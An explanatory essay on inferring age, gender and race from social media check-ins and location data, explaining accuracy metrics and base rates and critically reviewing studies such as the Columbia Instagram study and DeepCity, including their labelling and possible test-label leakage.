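# Inferring age, gender and race from online behaviour, and what it means for privacy

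## What demographic inference is and how its accuracy is measured

Demographic inference means estimating a person's age, gender, race or a similar trait from other data about that person. Suppose a user named Robin has an account on a photo-sharing app, with a bicycle as the profile picture and every optional profile field left blank. Over six months, Robin tags a college library, a taqueria and a gym in posts, likes the pages of a local radio station and a maker of football boots, and messages friends about an exam timetable. Robin never states an age, gender or race, but a company that holds this record can still estimate the probability that Robin belongs to a particular age group, gender or race.

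Marketers have long estimated people's demographic attributes to aim products at likely buyers, and forensic investigators have done so to work out who might be behind a message. The estimates are also useful to social scientists. Yang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models* that users rarely state their age, gender or race. A researcher who studies opinion online therefore often cannot tell whose opinions the sample contains. In *What demographic attributes do our digital footprints reveal?*, Hinds and Joinson (2018) found 327 studies up to October 2018 that automatically estimated at least one demographic attribute from online traces, including tweets, Facebook Likes, smartphone logs and check-ins (records that tie a user to a named place at a given time). Of these studies, 241 dealt with gender, 157 with age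 and only 20 with ethnicity or race.

### How a model makes the estimate

The pattern a model applies to Robin comes from data about other people. A developer starts with users whose traits the developer knows, perhaps because they answered a survey. Each user has a label, such as "woman" or "aged 25 to 34", and a list of features, like the places they tagged, the pages they liked and the words they used. In training, the model learns how strongly each feature is associated with each label. The developer then runs the model on users who have no label.

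Weak clues can add up to a much stronger prediction. Suppose that half the labelled users are women, so the odds that Robin is a woman start out even, and that 6% of the women but only 2% of the men have tagged Robin's gym. The tag is three times as common among women, so it raises the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If Robin also likes a page that is twice as common among women as among men, the odds become 6 to 1, or about 86%. Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the clues are independent within each group, which is seldom quite true, and many models fit all their weights together to allow for the overlap. Large language models can often do without a purpose-built training set because they learn associations between wording and demographic groups from the text they train on, but measuring their accuracy still requires labelled users.

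Robin's silence therefore gives limited protection. The 2023 paper *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data* points out that population-level information, such as a correlation, can be enough to infer an individual's attribute accurately. Removing Robin's record from the training data would barely change the weights.

### Inference, disclosure and re-identification

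Disclosure is a person's own statement of a trait, such as Robin posting "turning 21 today". If a model puts Robin in the 18-to-24 bracket, that is an inference, even if the bracket is right. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describes an inference in *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* as "something you create, as opposed to something that you collect or observe". In its example, a third party uses the public sale price of a house, £500,000, to infer that the buyer earns about £100,000 a year. The figure may be wrong, but it is now linked to the buyer's name, and the ICO still counts it as personal data. European and Californian law each define such data in their own way.

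Re-identification is a different act: working out which named person a record belongs to. Someone who matches a nameless trail of phone locations to Robin's home address has re-identified the trail and may have learned nothing about Robin's gender. A company can also label a nameless phone "woman, 18 to 24" without ever finding out whose it is. Domingo-Ferrer (2025), in *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?*, gives a tidy case of the latter kind. An attacker narrows a target down to several records and cannot tell which one is the target's, but all of them show much the same value for some confidential attribute, so the attacker learns the value anyway. (Domingo-Ferrer's name for this is "attribute disclosure". In database privacy, "disclosure" covers anything an outsider learns, whether or not the person said it.)

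Inference can also follow re-identification. In 2006 Netflix published film ratings from 500,000 subscribers, which it considered anonymous. Researchers matched some of the records to known users through a public film site, then inferred those users' apparent politics from the ratings. Removing names makes matching harder but doesn't prevent inferences about the person behind a record.

### Precision, recall and the kinds of F1

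To score a model, a developer holds back some labelled users during training, has the model guess their traits, and compares the guesses with the labels. The held-back users must be new to the model, which is harder to ensure with location data because observations from neighbouring places resemble each other and can leak information from the training set into the test set. Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, cite work in which holding back whole locations gave markedly different and more realistic scores.

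The invented table below shows a model that sorts 1,000 held-back users into three groups of very different sizes.

| Group | True members | Guesses for this group | Right guesses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 800 | 850 | 760 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| B | 150 | 120 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| C | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Precision is the share of the guesses for a group that are right, and recall is the share of the group's true members that the model finds. For group C the model made 30 guesses and got 10 right, a precision of 0.33; the group has 50 members, so recall is 0.20. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

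F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays low if either precision or recall is low. A model that put all 1,000 users in group C would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. Their ordinary average is 0.53, but their harmonic mean, the F1 score, is 0.10.

Papers usually summarise the rows in a single figure, and the choice of average can greatly change how good a model looks. The model got 850 of the 1,000 users right, so its accuracy is 0.85. Micro-F1, which pools all the guesses before scoring them, is also 0.85, because it equals accuracy when every user gets exactly one label, as Opitz (2024) shows in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*. Weighted F1 averages the three groups' F1 scores in proportion to group size and comes to 0.84. Macro-F1 averages them equally and comes to 0.59. A model that had learned nothing and placed everyone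 in group A would still have an accuracy of 0.80, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.30.

Of these averages, macro-F1 is more informative about how a model treats minorities, though the individual rows are better still. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, found two formulas in use under the name macro-F1. One averages the groups' F1 scores, as above; the other averages precision and recall across the groups first, then combines them. The two results agree to two decimal places for the table, but they can differ by as much as 0.5 in extreme cases, and the second formula can give a misleadingly high score to a model that leans heavily towards one group.

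### AUC

Many models give each user a score between 0 and 1, and someone else chooses the cutoff above which a score counts as a "yes". AUC, the "area under the curve", measures the quality of the scores without fixing a cutoff. The curve plots the share of group members correctly flagged against the share of non-members wrongly flagged, at every possible cutoff. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) derives that the area equals the chance that a random member of the group scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

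Suppose two members score 0.9 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The member scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a member and a non-member, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. With a cutoff of 0.35, the model flags both members and one non-member, for a precision of 67%. If we add nine copies of each non-member, the AUC stays at 0.83 because the member still scores higher in the same share of pairs. But the same cutoff now flags two members and ten non-members, so precision drops to 17%.

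AUC measures how well a model ranks people, but it indicates very little about how far to trust a particular "yes". *The Representation of Meaningful Precision, and Accuracy* (2024) warns that a model with an AUC of 0.9 can have a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.1. According to *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), there is no AUC above which a model becomes useful, because AUC ignores how serious the different mistakes are.

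### Base rates

The base rate, meaning the share of the population that belongs to the group, reduced precision in that example. The effect is large enough to change how most people would interpret a headline accuracy figure.

Suppose a test is right 80% of the time, for both members and non-members of a group, and is applied to 1,000 users, 10% of whom belong to the group. It correctly flags 80 of the 100 members and wrongly flags 180 of the 900 non-members, so about 69% of its 260 positive guesses are wrong. The odds form used for Robin's gym gives the same result. The starting odds are 1 to 9, and a positive result is four times as likely for a member as for a non-member (80% against 20%), so the odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. A positive result roughly triples the probability that a user belongs to the group, but the user is still more likely not to belong.

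If the group made up half of all users, 20% of the same test's positive guesses would be wrong. If it made up 1% of users, about 96% would be wrong. Doctors face the same problem when they screen for rare diseases. The usual mistake is to take the chance that someone with the disease tests positive as the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* gives the example of a prostate cancer test that comes back positive for about 86% of patients who have the cancer, which many people would take to mean that a positive result is almost conclusive.

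A stricter cutoff raises precision but usually lowers recall. To be right in four of every five positive guesses while still finding 80 of the 100 members, the test could wrongly flag only 20 of the 900 non-members, an error rate of 2.2% instead of 20%.

When few users belong to a group, a test can, after correction, give a sound estimate of the group's size even if most of the people it flags are not members. The test here flags 26% of users, although only 10% belong to the group. A researcher who knows its error rates can correct the estimate by subtracting the 20% false-alarm rate from 26%, then dividing by the 60-point difference between the 80% detection rate and the false-alarm rate, which gives 10%. But the researcher still can't tell which 80 of the 260 flagged people are members.

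### Where the labels come from

All these scores are calculated on the assumption that the labels are correct. The labels are usually called ground truth, which somewhat overstates their reliability, because developers get them in several ways and some are guesses.

Asking people is the best method for sensitive traits, but it is expensive. Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues note in *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics* (2020) that survey datasets therefore tend to be small or skewed. The one they used had about 3,600 users, 81% of them White and under 4% Asian. They also used a cheaper method, searching profiles for self-descriptions such as "Black woman" or "Asian guy", which gave them more than 100,000 users. These labels contain some errors, and people who state their race may post differently from people who don't, so a model trained on the first group may not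 work well on the second. Hinds and Joinson describe this problem in a study of political leaning, where classifiers did best on politicians, less well on users who stated their politics, and worst on users who only talked about politics. Published accuracy figures therefore depend on which users were tested, which matters to anyone in Robin's position.

Developers can also pay annotators to label profiles. Yang and colleagues had two trained annotators review each profile and a third settle disagreements. They judged age from birthday posts; gender from pronouns, first names and selfies; and race mainly from how the person looked in selfies. They dropped unclear profiles, which is a sensible way to get reliable labels. But this also makes the test easier, because it excludes people like Robin, whose profile shows a bicycle instead of a face and gives no pronouns.

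Some studies use face-analysis software instead of human annotators. *Wearing Many (Social) Hats* (2017) inferred gender and age from profile photos with two commercial services and kept the users on whom both agreed. Their agreement shows that the services respond to the same visual cues, but it doesn't show that they are right. Comparing the software with human labels is also a limited check, because people disagree with each other. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) had two people label race and ethnicity in 648 images that software had already labelled. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the score was 0.64 between the software and the people, and 0.65 between the two people.

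Annotators and face-analysis software both record perceived race or gender, which is an observer's judgement based on someone's appearance. Apart from the moral dispute over whether anyone should assign strangers to such categories, these labels can distort measures of accuracy because they may differ from how people describe themselves. Suppose 100 users describe themselves as Hispanic, and annotators working from photos label 60 of them Hispanic and 40 White. A model that copies the annotators perfectly has a recall of 100% against their labels and 60% against the users' own. A better model that found all 100 would score worse against the annotators' labels, because 40 of its correct answers would count as false positives.

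Observers' judgements of race match people's own descriptions more often for some groups than for others. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* (Lu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022) describes a US health survey in which observers agreed with 98% of people who called themselves White and 96% of those who called themselves Black, but with only 35% of Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander participants. A high score against perceived race may therefore hide the most error in the smallest groups, where macro-F1 and base rates are already a concern.

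Lu and colleagues prefer self-description wherever researchers can get it. They allow that an observer's view is informative in studies of discrimination, which seems right, because a landlord who turns away a tenant on sight acts on perceived race, whatever the tenant would write on a form. Self-descriptions can also change. In one analysis of US census data, about 6% of respondents gave a different race in 2010 than in 2000. In a survey of American adolescents in the mid-1990s, 12% gave different answers at school and at home.

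## Race inferred from Instagram photo locations

In 2015 Riederer, Zimmeck and colleagues at Columbia University used public Instagram data to study whether the places people tag in their photos are enough to estimate their race. They published the work in two versions, both titled *I Don't Have a Photograph, but You Can Have my Footprints*. The first, a four-page paper for ICWSM, a conference on social media, mainly compares how far different groups travel. The second, which came out that November at COSN, a conference on online social networks, covers prediction. Despite the title, the team did have photographs, and used them to label the users' race and gender.

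### The crawl and the labels

Many Instagram photos carried a geotag, which records coordinates. The team started from the account of Instagram's founder, where a large and varied set of people leave comments, and followed comments and likes from user to user. It skipped anyone with no geotagged photo among their first 45. The crawl covered 2011 to 2013 and collected 35,307,441 location points from 118,374 users, or about 300 points each. Columbia did not require approval from its ethics board, because the data were already public.

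The team then picked out users from the New York and Los Angeles areas. To exclude tourists, it kept only people with more than half of their check-ins in the region, counting each geotagged photo as a check-in. It took each user's home to be the census tract with the most check-ins. A census tract is a small US statistical area, often a few city blocks, with published population figures. Someone who took more geotagged photos at work than at home could be assigned the wrong home tract.

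Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, judged users' ethnicity and gender from their photos. The ethnic categories followed the 2010 census: Hispanic, white, African American and other, plus a "couldn't tell" option. Two workers labelled each user, a third broke ties, and the researchers decided any cases that still had no majority. This produced ethnicity labels for 1,015 users and gender labels for 241 New York users.

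The workers agreed more about gender than about ethnicity. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.85 for gender, 0.74 for ethnicity in Los Angeles and 0.68 for ethnicity in New York. By the convention the team cites, values above 0.8 are good and values below 0.67 are dubious, so agreement on ethnicity in New York was barely above the dubious range.

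### How far each group travelled

The ICWSM paper compares groups by daily range, the greatest straight-line distance between any two places a user tagged in one day. For each user, the team calculated the maximum and median range on weekdays and the median range at night. White users tended to have a much greater maximum range than other users.

The study compared white users with each of three minority groups on three measures in two cities, making 18 comparisons. Eight showed a statistically significant difference. At the 5% threshold the team used, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 18, so eight is well above chance, although the comparisons overlap because the same white users appear in several of them. Only one of the 18 comparisons between minority groups was significant, so the study gives no real evidence that these groups differed from each other in how far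 they travelled. At night, all the ethnic groups had very similar ranges.

Men's and women's ranges differed significantly only at night, when women's median range was shorter. The team suggests safety concerns as one possible reason. In New York, women also made more trips to places over about eight miles from home, which the team thinks could reflect holidays or longer commutes. These explanations are plausible, but the study did not test them.

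The location data were also sparse. In the seasonal samples that the team compared with earlier phone-record studies, the median user had one location point a day, against at least eight in the phone records. Calculating a range requires at least two different places, so the team had to drop every day on which a user tagged only one. The ranges therefore describe only days when people posted from more than one place, which may well be outings rather than ordinary days.

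More recent work also finds that movement alone is a weak clue to gender. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) describes models trained on 18 features of people's movements, such as how far they ranged, how regular they were and how often they returned to the same places. The models separated men from women with an AUC of 0.559, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. They did better at separating people above and below the median income, with an AUC of 0.708.

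### Separating white from minority users

The COSN version of the Columbia study used the places people visited as well as distance. Its main result was that the team could separate white users from minority users with an AUC of 0.76 using only visited locations and travel patterns, according to *Privacy Implications of Machine Learning*, a lecture to Columbia students (Zimmeck, 2016).

This is clearly better than guessing, but it would be a poor basis for a decision about any one person. The AUC doesn't determine an error rate, but a rough estimate is possible if the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff midway between the two curves would then classify about 69% of each group correctly. If minorities made up a fifth of the population, only about 36% of the people flagged as minority would be correctly flagged, because the majority is four times as large and would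 produce more false matches than there were true ones.

The model's task was also easier than identifying a person's race. The "minority" category combines Black and Hispanic users, so the result does not show that locations can distinguish the two groups. Travel distance would probably help little with that, because the minority groups' ranges were so similar. The places visited might help more, since Black and Hispanic residents often live in different neighbourhoods.

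### Segregation as the source of the signal

Location can reveal something about race only if racial groups are unevenly spread across places, and a home address reveals more in a more segregated city. In a city that is 40% white, the odds that a randomly chosen resident is white are 2 to 3. If one tract is 80% white, the odds for someone who lives there are 4 to 1, six times higher. If every tract were 40% white, knowing someone's tract would not change the odds.

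*Emotions, Demographics and Sociability in Twitter Interactions* (2015), which matched 6 million geotagged tweets to tracts in Los Angeles County, describes a census tract as an area of about 4,000 residents on average, designed to be relatively homogeneous. This makes tracts well suited to inferring race. They are nearly useless for inferring gender, because men and women mostly live in the same neighbourhoods, and often in the same homes, which leaves most tracts close to half female. Models that guess gender from check-ins need other clues, such as the type of venue and the hour of the visit.

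A home address should usually be a stronger clue to a person's race than a single place they visit. People leave their neighbourhoods to work, study and shop, and the other visitors to a downtown tract may differ greatly in racial makeup from its residents. Brown University (2021), in an article on the researcher Candipan's work with tweets from 2013 to 2015, notes that before mobile devices spread, relatively little was known about whether residential separation extended to people's regular movements. GPS data suggest that it does so only in part. Stanford HAI's *How Segregated are We?* (2020) reports that people's day-to-day experiences are less segregated than traditional measures suggest.

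The Stanford result is complicated to use as evidence here because the researchers did not know the race of the phones' owners, according to Stanford GSB, the university's business school. They estimated each phone's home location, then used the area's demographics to infer whether the owner was likely to be white. The study therefore relied on residential segregation to assign race when measuring segregation in daily life. This is reasonable for estimating averages over many phones, but some individual assignments must be wrong.

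### FindYou, a tool that shows users the inference

*FindYou* (Riederer, Echikson and colleagues, 2015) describes a website that some of the Columbia researchers went on to build to show people what might be inferred from their own location data. Users imported location data from Instagram, Twitter or Foursquare (a service for reviewing and recommending places), or entered places by clicking on a map. The site matched each pair of coordinates to a census tract, looked up the tract's figures for race, income, age and households with children, and averaged those figures over all the user's visits. For each trait, it guessed the category with the largest average share. Users could say whether the guess about their race was right.

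Suppose the library, taqueria and gym that Robin tagged are in three different tracts, with residents from three groups.

| Place | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Taqueria | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Gym | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Average after one visit to each | 40% | 43% | 17% |
| Average after a second library visit | 47.5% | 37.5% | 15% |

After three visits, the method guesses group B, by 43% to 40%. Then Robin tags the library again before an exam, and the guess changes to group A. A second visit to the same library is hardly new evidence about race, but the method gives it as much weight as the first. If Robin lives near the gym, the home tract alone would have given group B a 60% share, and the library visits have outweighed that better evidence.

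The 43% is the average share of group B residents in the places Robin visited. It equals the probability that Robin belongs to group B only if Robin resembles a randomly chosen resident of a tract picked at random from the visits. Even then, the guess would be wrong more often than right. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) used almost the same calculation on 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users, averaging the racial make-up of the small census areas from which each user tweeted. It warns that reading the result as a probability of race takes "strong assumptions", and instead calls it a rough proxy for the likely demographics of the author and the neighbourhood.

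Picking the largest share also creates a problem for small groups. Group C is not the largest in any of the three tracts, so no combination of visits to them could lead to a guess of C. The method would misclassify every member of group C who stayed within these tracts, and its recall for the group would be zero.

Research on census privacy also focuses on the people whom a local-majority guess misses. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) describes a 2023 analysis by Abowd and colleagues of an attack that reconstructs census records. They excluded everyone who belonged to the majority race or ethnicity in their census block, treating them as no longer vulnerable. They found that an attacker could predict race or ethnicity with 95% precision for 0.3% of the population. Excluding the majority makes sense for judging what a particular data release adds, since a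 neighbourhood's make-up already reveals the local majority. But it leaves out people in that majority who do not want strangers to guess their race.

Researchers can keep the shares as probabilities instead of assigning each person to one group. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) did this to check whether a model that predicts people's movements in Texas worked equally well for different racial groups. It gave each user a probability for each group, based on the make-up of their home postal area, and used the probabilities only in aggregate, never as ground truth. A resident of the gym's tract would then count as 10% A, 60% B and 30% C, so group C would still be included. Race estimates that combine an address with a surname add information about the individual to the figures for the area.

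Riederer, Echikson and colleagues chose averaging over more complex methods, such as neural networks, because ordinary users could follow it. They accepted that some predictions would be inaccurate but thought them useful for showing that such inferences are possible. Their paper gives no accuracy figures. Martineau (2016) calls the tool's inferences "relatively accurate" in *Columbia, Google Data Researchers Find Your Secret Web Identity Isn’t as Safe*, a university article that uses the tool's later name, "You Are Where You Go". That claim is hard to assess without a test. In the same article, Riederer warns that companies "no longer have to be very sophisticated" to get location data and use it.

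Some of the harms that worried the Columbia researchers could occur without an accurate guess of someone's race. *Columbia and Google Researchers Identify New Privacy Concerns for Mobility Metadata*, from Columbia's Data Science Institute, warns that inferred ethnicity could be used to discriminate in housing, lending and health care. A wrong guess could still lead a lender to refuse someone a loan. The FindYou paper also raises "digital red-lining", named after the old practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods, and cites newspaper evidence that a company changed its online prices according to how far customers seemed to be from a competitor's store. In a segregated city, prices that vary by neighbourhood can easily vary by race too, even if the company never estimates anyone's race.

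### Perceived ethnicity and the white Hispanic adjustment

The labels in the Columbia study record how crowd workers perceived people in photos, and the team found signs that these perceptions were skewed. Compared with the census, the labels included too few Hispanic users, even after the team allowed for different rates of internet and Instagram use. Earlier studies had found that ethnicity made no significant difference to whether people kept their profiles private, and that Hispanic users were no less active online, so neither factor seemed to explain the shortfall. The crowd workers also disagreed no more about the Hispanic label than about others. The team concluded that the workers may have labelled many white Hispanic users as non-Hispanic white.

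To correct for this, the team moved some labels from white to Hispanic, based on the census percentage of white Hispanics. For example, if workers labelled 50 of a county's 100 users white and 15 Hispanic, and the census counted 10% of residents as white Hispanics, the adjusted totals would be 40 white and 25 Hispanic. After the adjustments, eight of the 11 counties in the New York area did not differ significantly from the census in ethnic make-up.

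The agreement with the census is weaker support for the labels than it may seem. Some of it is built in, because the size of the correction comes from the census. The samples were also small, and tests on small samples often miss real differences. The team's rule allowed a test when the average expected count was as low as two users per category.

More importantly for inference, the adjustment corrects the totals but doesn't identify which ten or so of the 50 "white" users in the invented county are Hispanic. If the COSN model learned from the workers' original labels, correctly picking up on those users' Hispanic neighbourhoods would lower its AUC. The mislabelling could also raise the AUC, if people whom strangers readily see as Hispanic live in more segregated areas than Hispanic people whom strangers take for white. It is hard to say which effect is larger without asking the users.

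A larger follow-up did not settle this. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes data that Riederer and Chaintreau used in 2017 to study fairness in location-based advertising. The data included about a million photos from some 40,000 Instagram users, again from New York and Los Angeles. This time face-analysis software assigned race and two research assistants checked the labels, so the labels still recorded how people looked.

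### Whose locations the study covers

Both cities are large and have big minority populations. The size of the signal should vary with how segregated a city is, so the AUC of 0.76 may not hold in a small town or in a country with different settlement patterns. FindYou worked only in the United States because it relied on US census data, and its creators noted that other countries' censuses use different categories. Ethnic differences in where people go also appear outside the United States. *Ethnic Diversity and Spatial Dynamics in Google Maps Reviews* (Mensah, Cannanure and Weber, 2025) combined reviews with demographic data in a German border city and found patterns in how ethnic groups engaged with places.

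The Columbia crawl covered only public accounts, which left out more women than men. In a survey the team cites, 86% of women and 74% of men kept their social network profile private. In the Bronx, 38% of the labelled users were women, against 53% of residents in the census. The team reports that adjusting for privacy settings and for internet and Instagram use raised the figure to 50%. Dividing the observed shares by the rates the paper quotes gives only about 41%, so the 50% figure must depend on some further detail of the adjustment.

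*#FoodPorn* (2015), a study of Instagram posts from restaurants, notes that the app left location off by default, so people who tagged a place did so on purpose. They may have favoured places where they were happy to be seen, which would make their records less typical of where they spent their time. Phones that log location in the background produce a fuller record, but not equally for everyone. *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (2025) found that New York tracts with high percentages of Black residents tend to produce less mobility data. For the tract with the most Black residents, the shortfall associated with race was 13 percentage points relative to the median tract. Estimates for these residents are likely to be less reliable because there are fewer data points per person.

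The study is least informative about people like Robin. The team told the crowd workers to disregard accounts if they were unsure who the owner was, which would probably have excluded Robin. Most of the remaining users had profiles that already showed their apparent race to any visitor, so guessing it from location revealed little new about them, but it might reveal a good deal about Robin. Once trained, the model needs no photograph and would produce a score for Robin as readily as for anyone else. That score may be less accurate if people who keep their faces off Instagram live and travel differently from those who don't, and the Columbia labels can't be used to check whether they do.

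## Gender, race and age inferred from check-ins

A user's census tract reveals little about gender, but the type of venue they visit and the hour of the visit can reveal more. In *You Are Where You Go* (2015), Zhong, Yuan and colleagues used these clues in a method called L2P, or "location to profile". (A later Columbia website with the same name is a separate project.) They collected the profiles of 159,530 verified users of an online social network and used their check-ins to predict gender, age, education and marital status.

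### Tensor factorisation in L2P

L2P uses the location and time of each check-in and the type of venue. To describe the venue, Zhong and colleagues added material from customer review sites and social networks. L2P stores all this in a tensor, a table with more than two dimensions. Pang and Zhang (2016) describe this tensor in *DeepCity*, a paper on their own later method. The first dimension lists users, the second lists combinations of location and time, and the third holds what is known about the venue.

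Such a table is huge and almost empty. With 1,000 users, 200 combinations of area and time, and 50 venue types, it would have 10 million cells. If every user has 100 check-ins, at least 99% of the cells contain a zero. Two people with similar habits may not share any filled cells, so comparing users cell by cell would reveal little.

Tensor factorisation replaces the big table with a few small ones that reproduce it approximately. L2P uses a version called Tucker decomposition, which estimates the count for user i, place-time j and venue type k as

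count(i, j, k) ≈ sum over p, q, r of G(p, q, r) × A(i, p) × B(j, q) × C(k, r)

Table A has a short row of numbers for each user, B has one for each place-time, and C has one for each venue type. Table G records how strongly the patterns in the other three tables go together. With 10 patterns for users, 8 for place-times and 5 for venue types, the four tables hold 12,250 numbers instead of 10 million. The method can fit the counts with so few numbers only by capturing habits that many users share. Two people who tag different gyms before work can therefore have similar rows in table A. A standard classifier then learns from labelled users which rows tend to belong to men and which to women.

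Zhong and colleagues report that L2P substantially outperformed the models they compared it with on precision, recall, F1 and AUC. Pang and Zhang ran L2P on a different dataset, of Instagram check-ins, and the AUC they reported for gender rose from about 0.65 in one version of their paper to as high as 0.85 in the next.

### DeepCity's graph of users, places and hours

Pang and Zhang matched a list of Foursquare venues to Instagram's list and downloaded every check-in at each venue. This gave them 42.9 million check-ins from about 2.9 million accounts in New York, Los Angeles and London. They tested DeepCity on 26,050 active users (those with at least 20 check-ins), who make up less than 1% of the accounts.

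DeepCity first builds a graph whose nodes are users and place-hours. A place-hour is a venue at a given hour of the day, so a gym at 7 a.m. and the same gym at 7 p.m. are different nodes. A line joins each user to every place-hour they have checked in at, with a weight in each direction. If Robin has 20 check-ins and 5 of them are at the gym at 7 a.m., the weight from Robin to that node is 5/20, or 0.25. If the node has 50 check-ins, the weight back to Robin is 5/50, or 0.1.

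Many of these links are useless for guessing gender. Two people who pass through the same metro station at 8 a.m. may have nothing in common except a commute. Pang and Zhang therefore score each place-hour by how far its crowd differs from the crowd overall, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For gender, the score is

score = w × ln(w / W) + m × ln(m / M)

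where w and m are the shares of check-ins at the place-hour by women and men, and W and M are their shares of all check-ins. Suppose women make 90% of the check-ins at a venue and 50% overall. The score is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or about 0.37. A venue with 60% women scores only 0.02, an evenly mixed one scores 0, and one with no men at all scores 0.69.

A venue with 90% men would also score 0.37, because the formula measures how unusual a crowd is, regardless of whether it skews male or female. The direction of the skew has to be inferred from the other people who go there.

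The most male place-hours in New York and Los Angeles were gyms in the morning, and in London they were football stadiums in the evening. The most female included a library in New York, a theatre in Los Angeles and a themed restaurant in London. Robin's library and gym might shift the gender estimate in opposite directions. The ten most skewed place-hours in Los Angeles also included late hours at The Abbey and Micky's, two gay bars in West Hollywood. A check-in there may be a clue to a user's sexual orientation as well as their gender, although Pang and Zhang did not try to predict orientation.

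### From random walks to a prediction

DeepCity multiplies the weight of each link from a user to a place-hour by the place-hour's score. Suppose a user has made 16 of 20 check-ins at a station where women make 60% of check-ins, and the other 4 at the venue where women make 90%. Without the scores, a random step from this user would lead to the venue 20% of the time. With the scores, the weights become 0.8 × 0.020 for the station and 0.2 × 0.368 for the venue, so the step leads to the venue about 82% of the time.

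The program then takes ten random walks of 80 steps from each node in the graph. A walk steps from a user to a place-hour they tagged, then to any user who tagged that place-hour, including the same one, and so on. People who tag the same skewed places appear near each other repeatedly in the walks.

The next stage borrows a tool from language processing called Skip-gram. Its original purpose was to give each word a vector, meaning a list of numbers, from which a program can predict the words that appear nearby. DeepCity treats each walk as a sentence and each node as a word, and gives every node a vector of 128 numbers. The probability that node n appears near node v is

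p(n | v) = exp(n · v) / sum over all nodes m of exp(m · v)

where the dot stands for multiplying two vectors number by number and adding up the results. Training adjusts the vectors to make the observed neighbours as probable as possible. The sum over all nodes is slow to compute, so the program uses a shortcut called negative sampling, which contrasts each true neighbour with a few randomly chosen nodes. Users with similar neighbours finish with similar vectors.

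Finally, a logistic regression turns each user's vector into a prediction. It multiplies the 128 numbers by learned weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. Pang and Zhang trained it on 70% of the users, tested it on the other 30%, and averaged the results over ten random splits. They built separate walks and vectors for gender, race and age because the skew scores differ by trait.

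### What the scores mean for gender, race and age

DeepCity's AUC for gender was 0.95 in all three cities, with a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.80. If that result held up, it would be a far stronger inference than the Columbia study's separation of white from minority users, which had an AUC of 0.76.

For race, micro-F1 was 0.93 in New York, 0.92 in Los Angeles and 0.95 in London. These scores are higher than the gender result, but most users belonged to one group, which alone can produce a high micro-F1. In New York, matrix factorisation, a weak baseline that used only records of who had been where, reached a micro-F1 of 0.85 and a macro-F1 of 0.31. It probably did little more than put everyone in the largest group. If that group contained 85% of the users, this would give almost exactly the same scores, because F1 would be 0.92 for the large group and 0 for the other two, an average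 of 0.31.

DeepCity's macro-F1 for race was 0.72 in New York, 0.66 in Los Angeles and 0.62 in London. It therefore did much better than always guessing the majority group, but much worse on at least one small group than a score of 0.93 suggests. This is clearest in London, which had the highest micro-F1 of the three cities and the lowest macro-F1.

Age was harder to infer. Pang and Zhang divided users into three groups of equal size, aged 15–20, 21–25 and 26–36, so random guessing would score about 0.33. DeepCity's macro-F1 was between 0.52 and 0.54.

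The results also depend on how many check-ins a person posts. The AUC for gender rose almost linearly as Pang and Zhang raised the minimum number of check-ins, and was close to 0.9 when the minimum was ten. They did not test people with only a few check-ins, who probably make up most of the 2.9 million accounts.

### Labels from confident face analysis

Pang and Zhang got the gender, race and age labels by running users' profile photos through Face++, a commercial face-analysis program. None of the users had stated these traits themselves. The study kept only photos of one person for which Face++ reported more than 95% confidence in both gender and race and gave an age range of five years or less.

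These filters remove many bad labels, and a study of this size could hardly avoid using some automatic method. But they also select the people whose appearance best fits the software's categories. If those people also have more typical habits, such as if men who look conventionally masculine are more likely to tag a gym, the scores will overstate how accurate the predictions are for everyone else. DeepCity's AUC also measures only how well DeepCity reproduces the software's labels.

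The age filter removed most people over 36, so the results don't show how well check-ins distinguish the middle-aged from the old. The filter may also have lowered the age score, because the middle group spans only five years and estimates that can be off by several years will put many people in the wrong group.

A more basic problem with the race labels is that Face++ had no Hispanic category, even though the study covered New York and Los Angeles. The paper gives the software's three categories as Asian, White and African. Hispanic users were either put into one of these groups or dropped because the software was unsure. The Columbia researchers had worried that crowd workers were undercounting Hispanic users, whom Face++ could not label as Hispanic at all.

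### Possible leakage of the test labels

The skew scores raise a more serious doubt, because calculating them requires the gender of the people who tagged each place. Pang and Zhang define the scores in terms of all check-ins by women and men, with no exception for test users. They also write that they split the "learned features" into training and test sets, which means that they made the split after computing the scores, walks and vectors. If so, the test users' own gender labels helped shape the vectors that the model then used to predict those labels.

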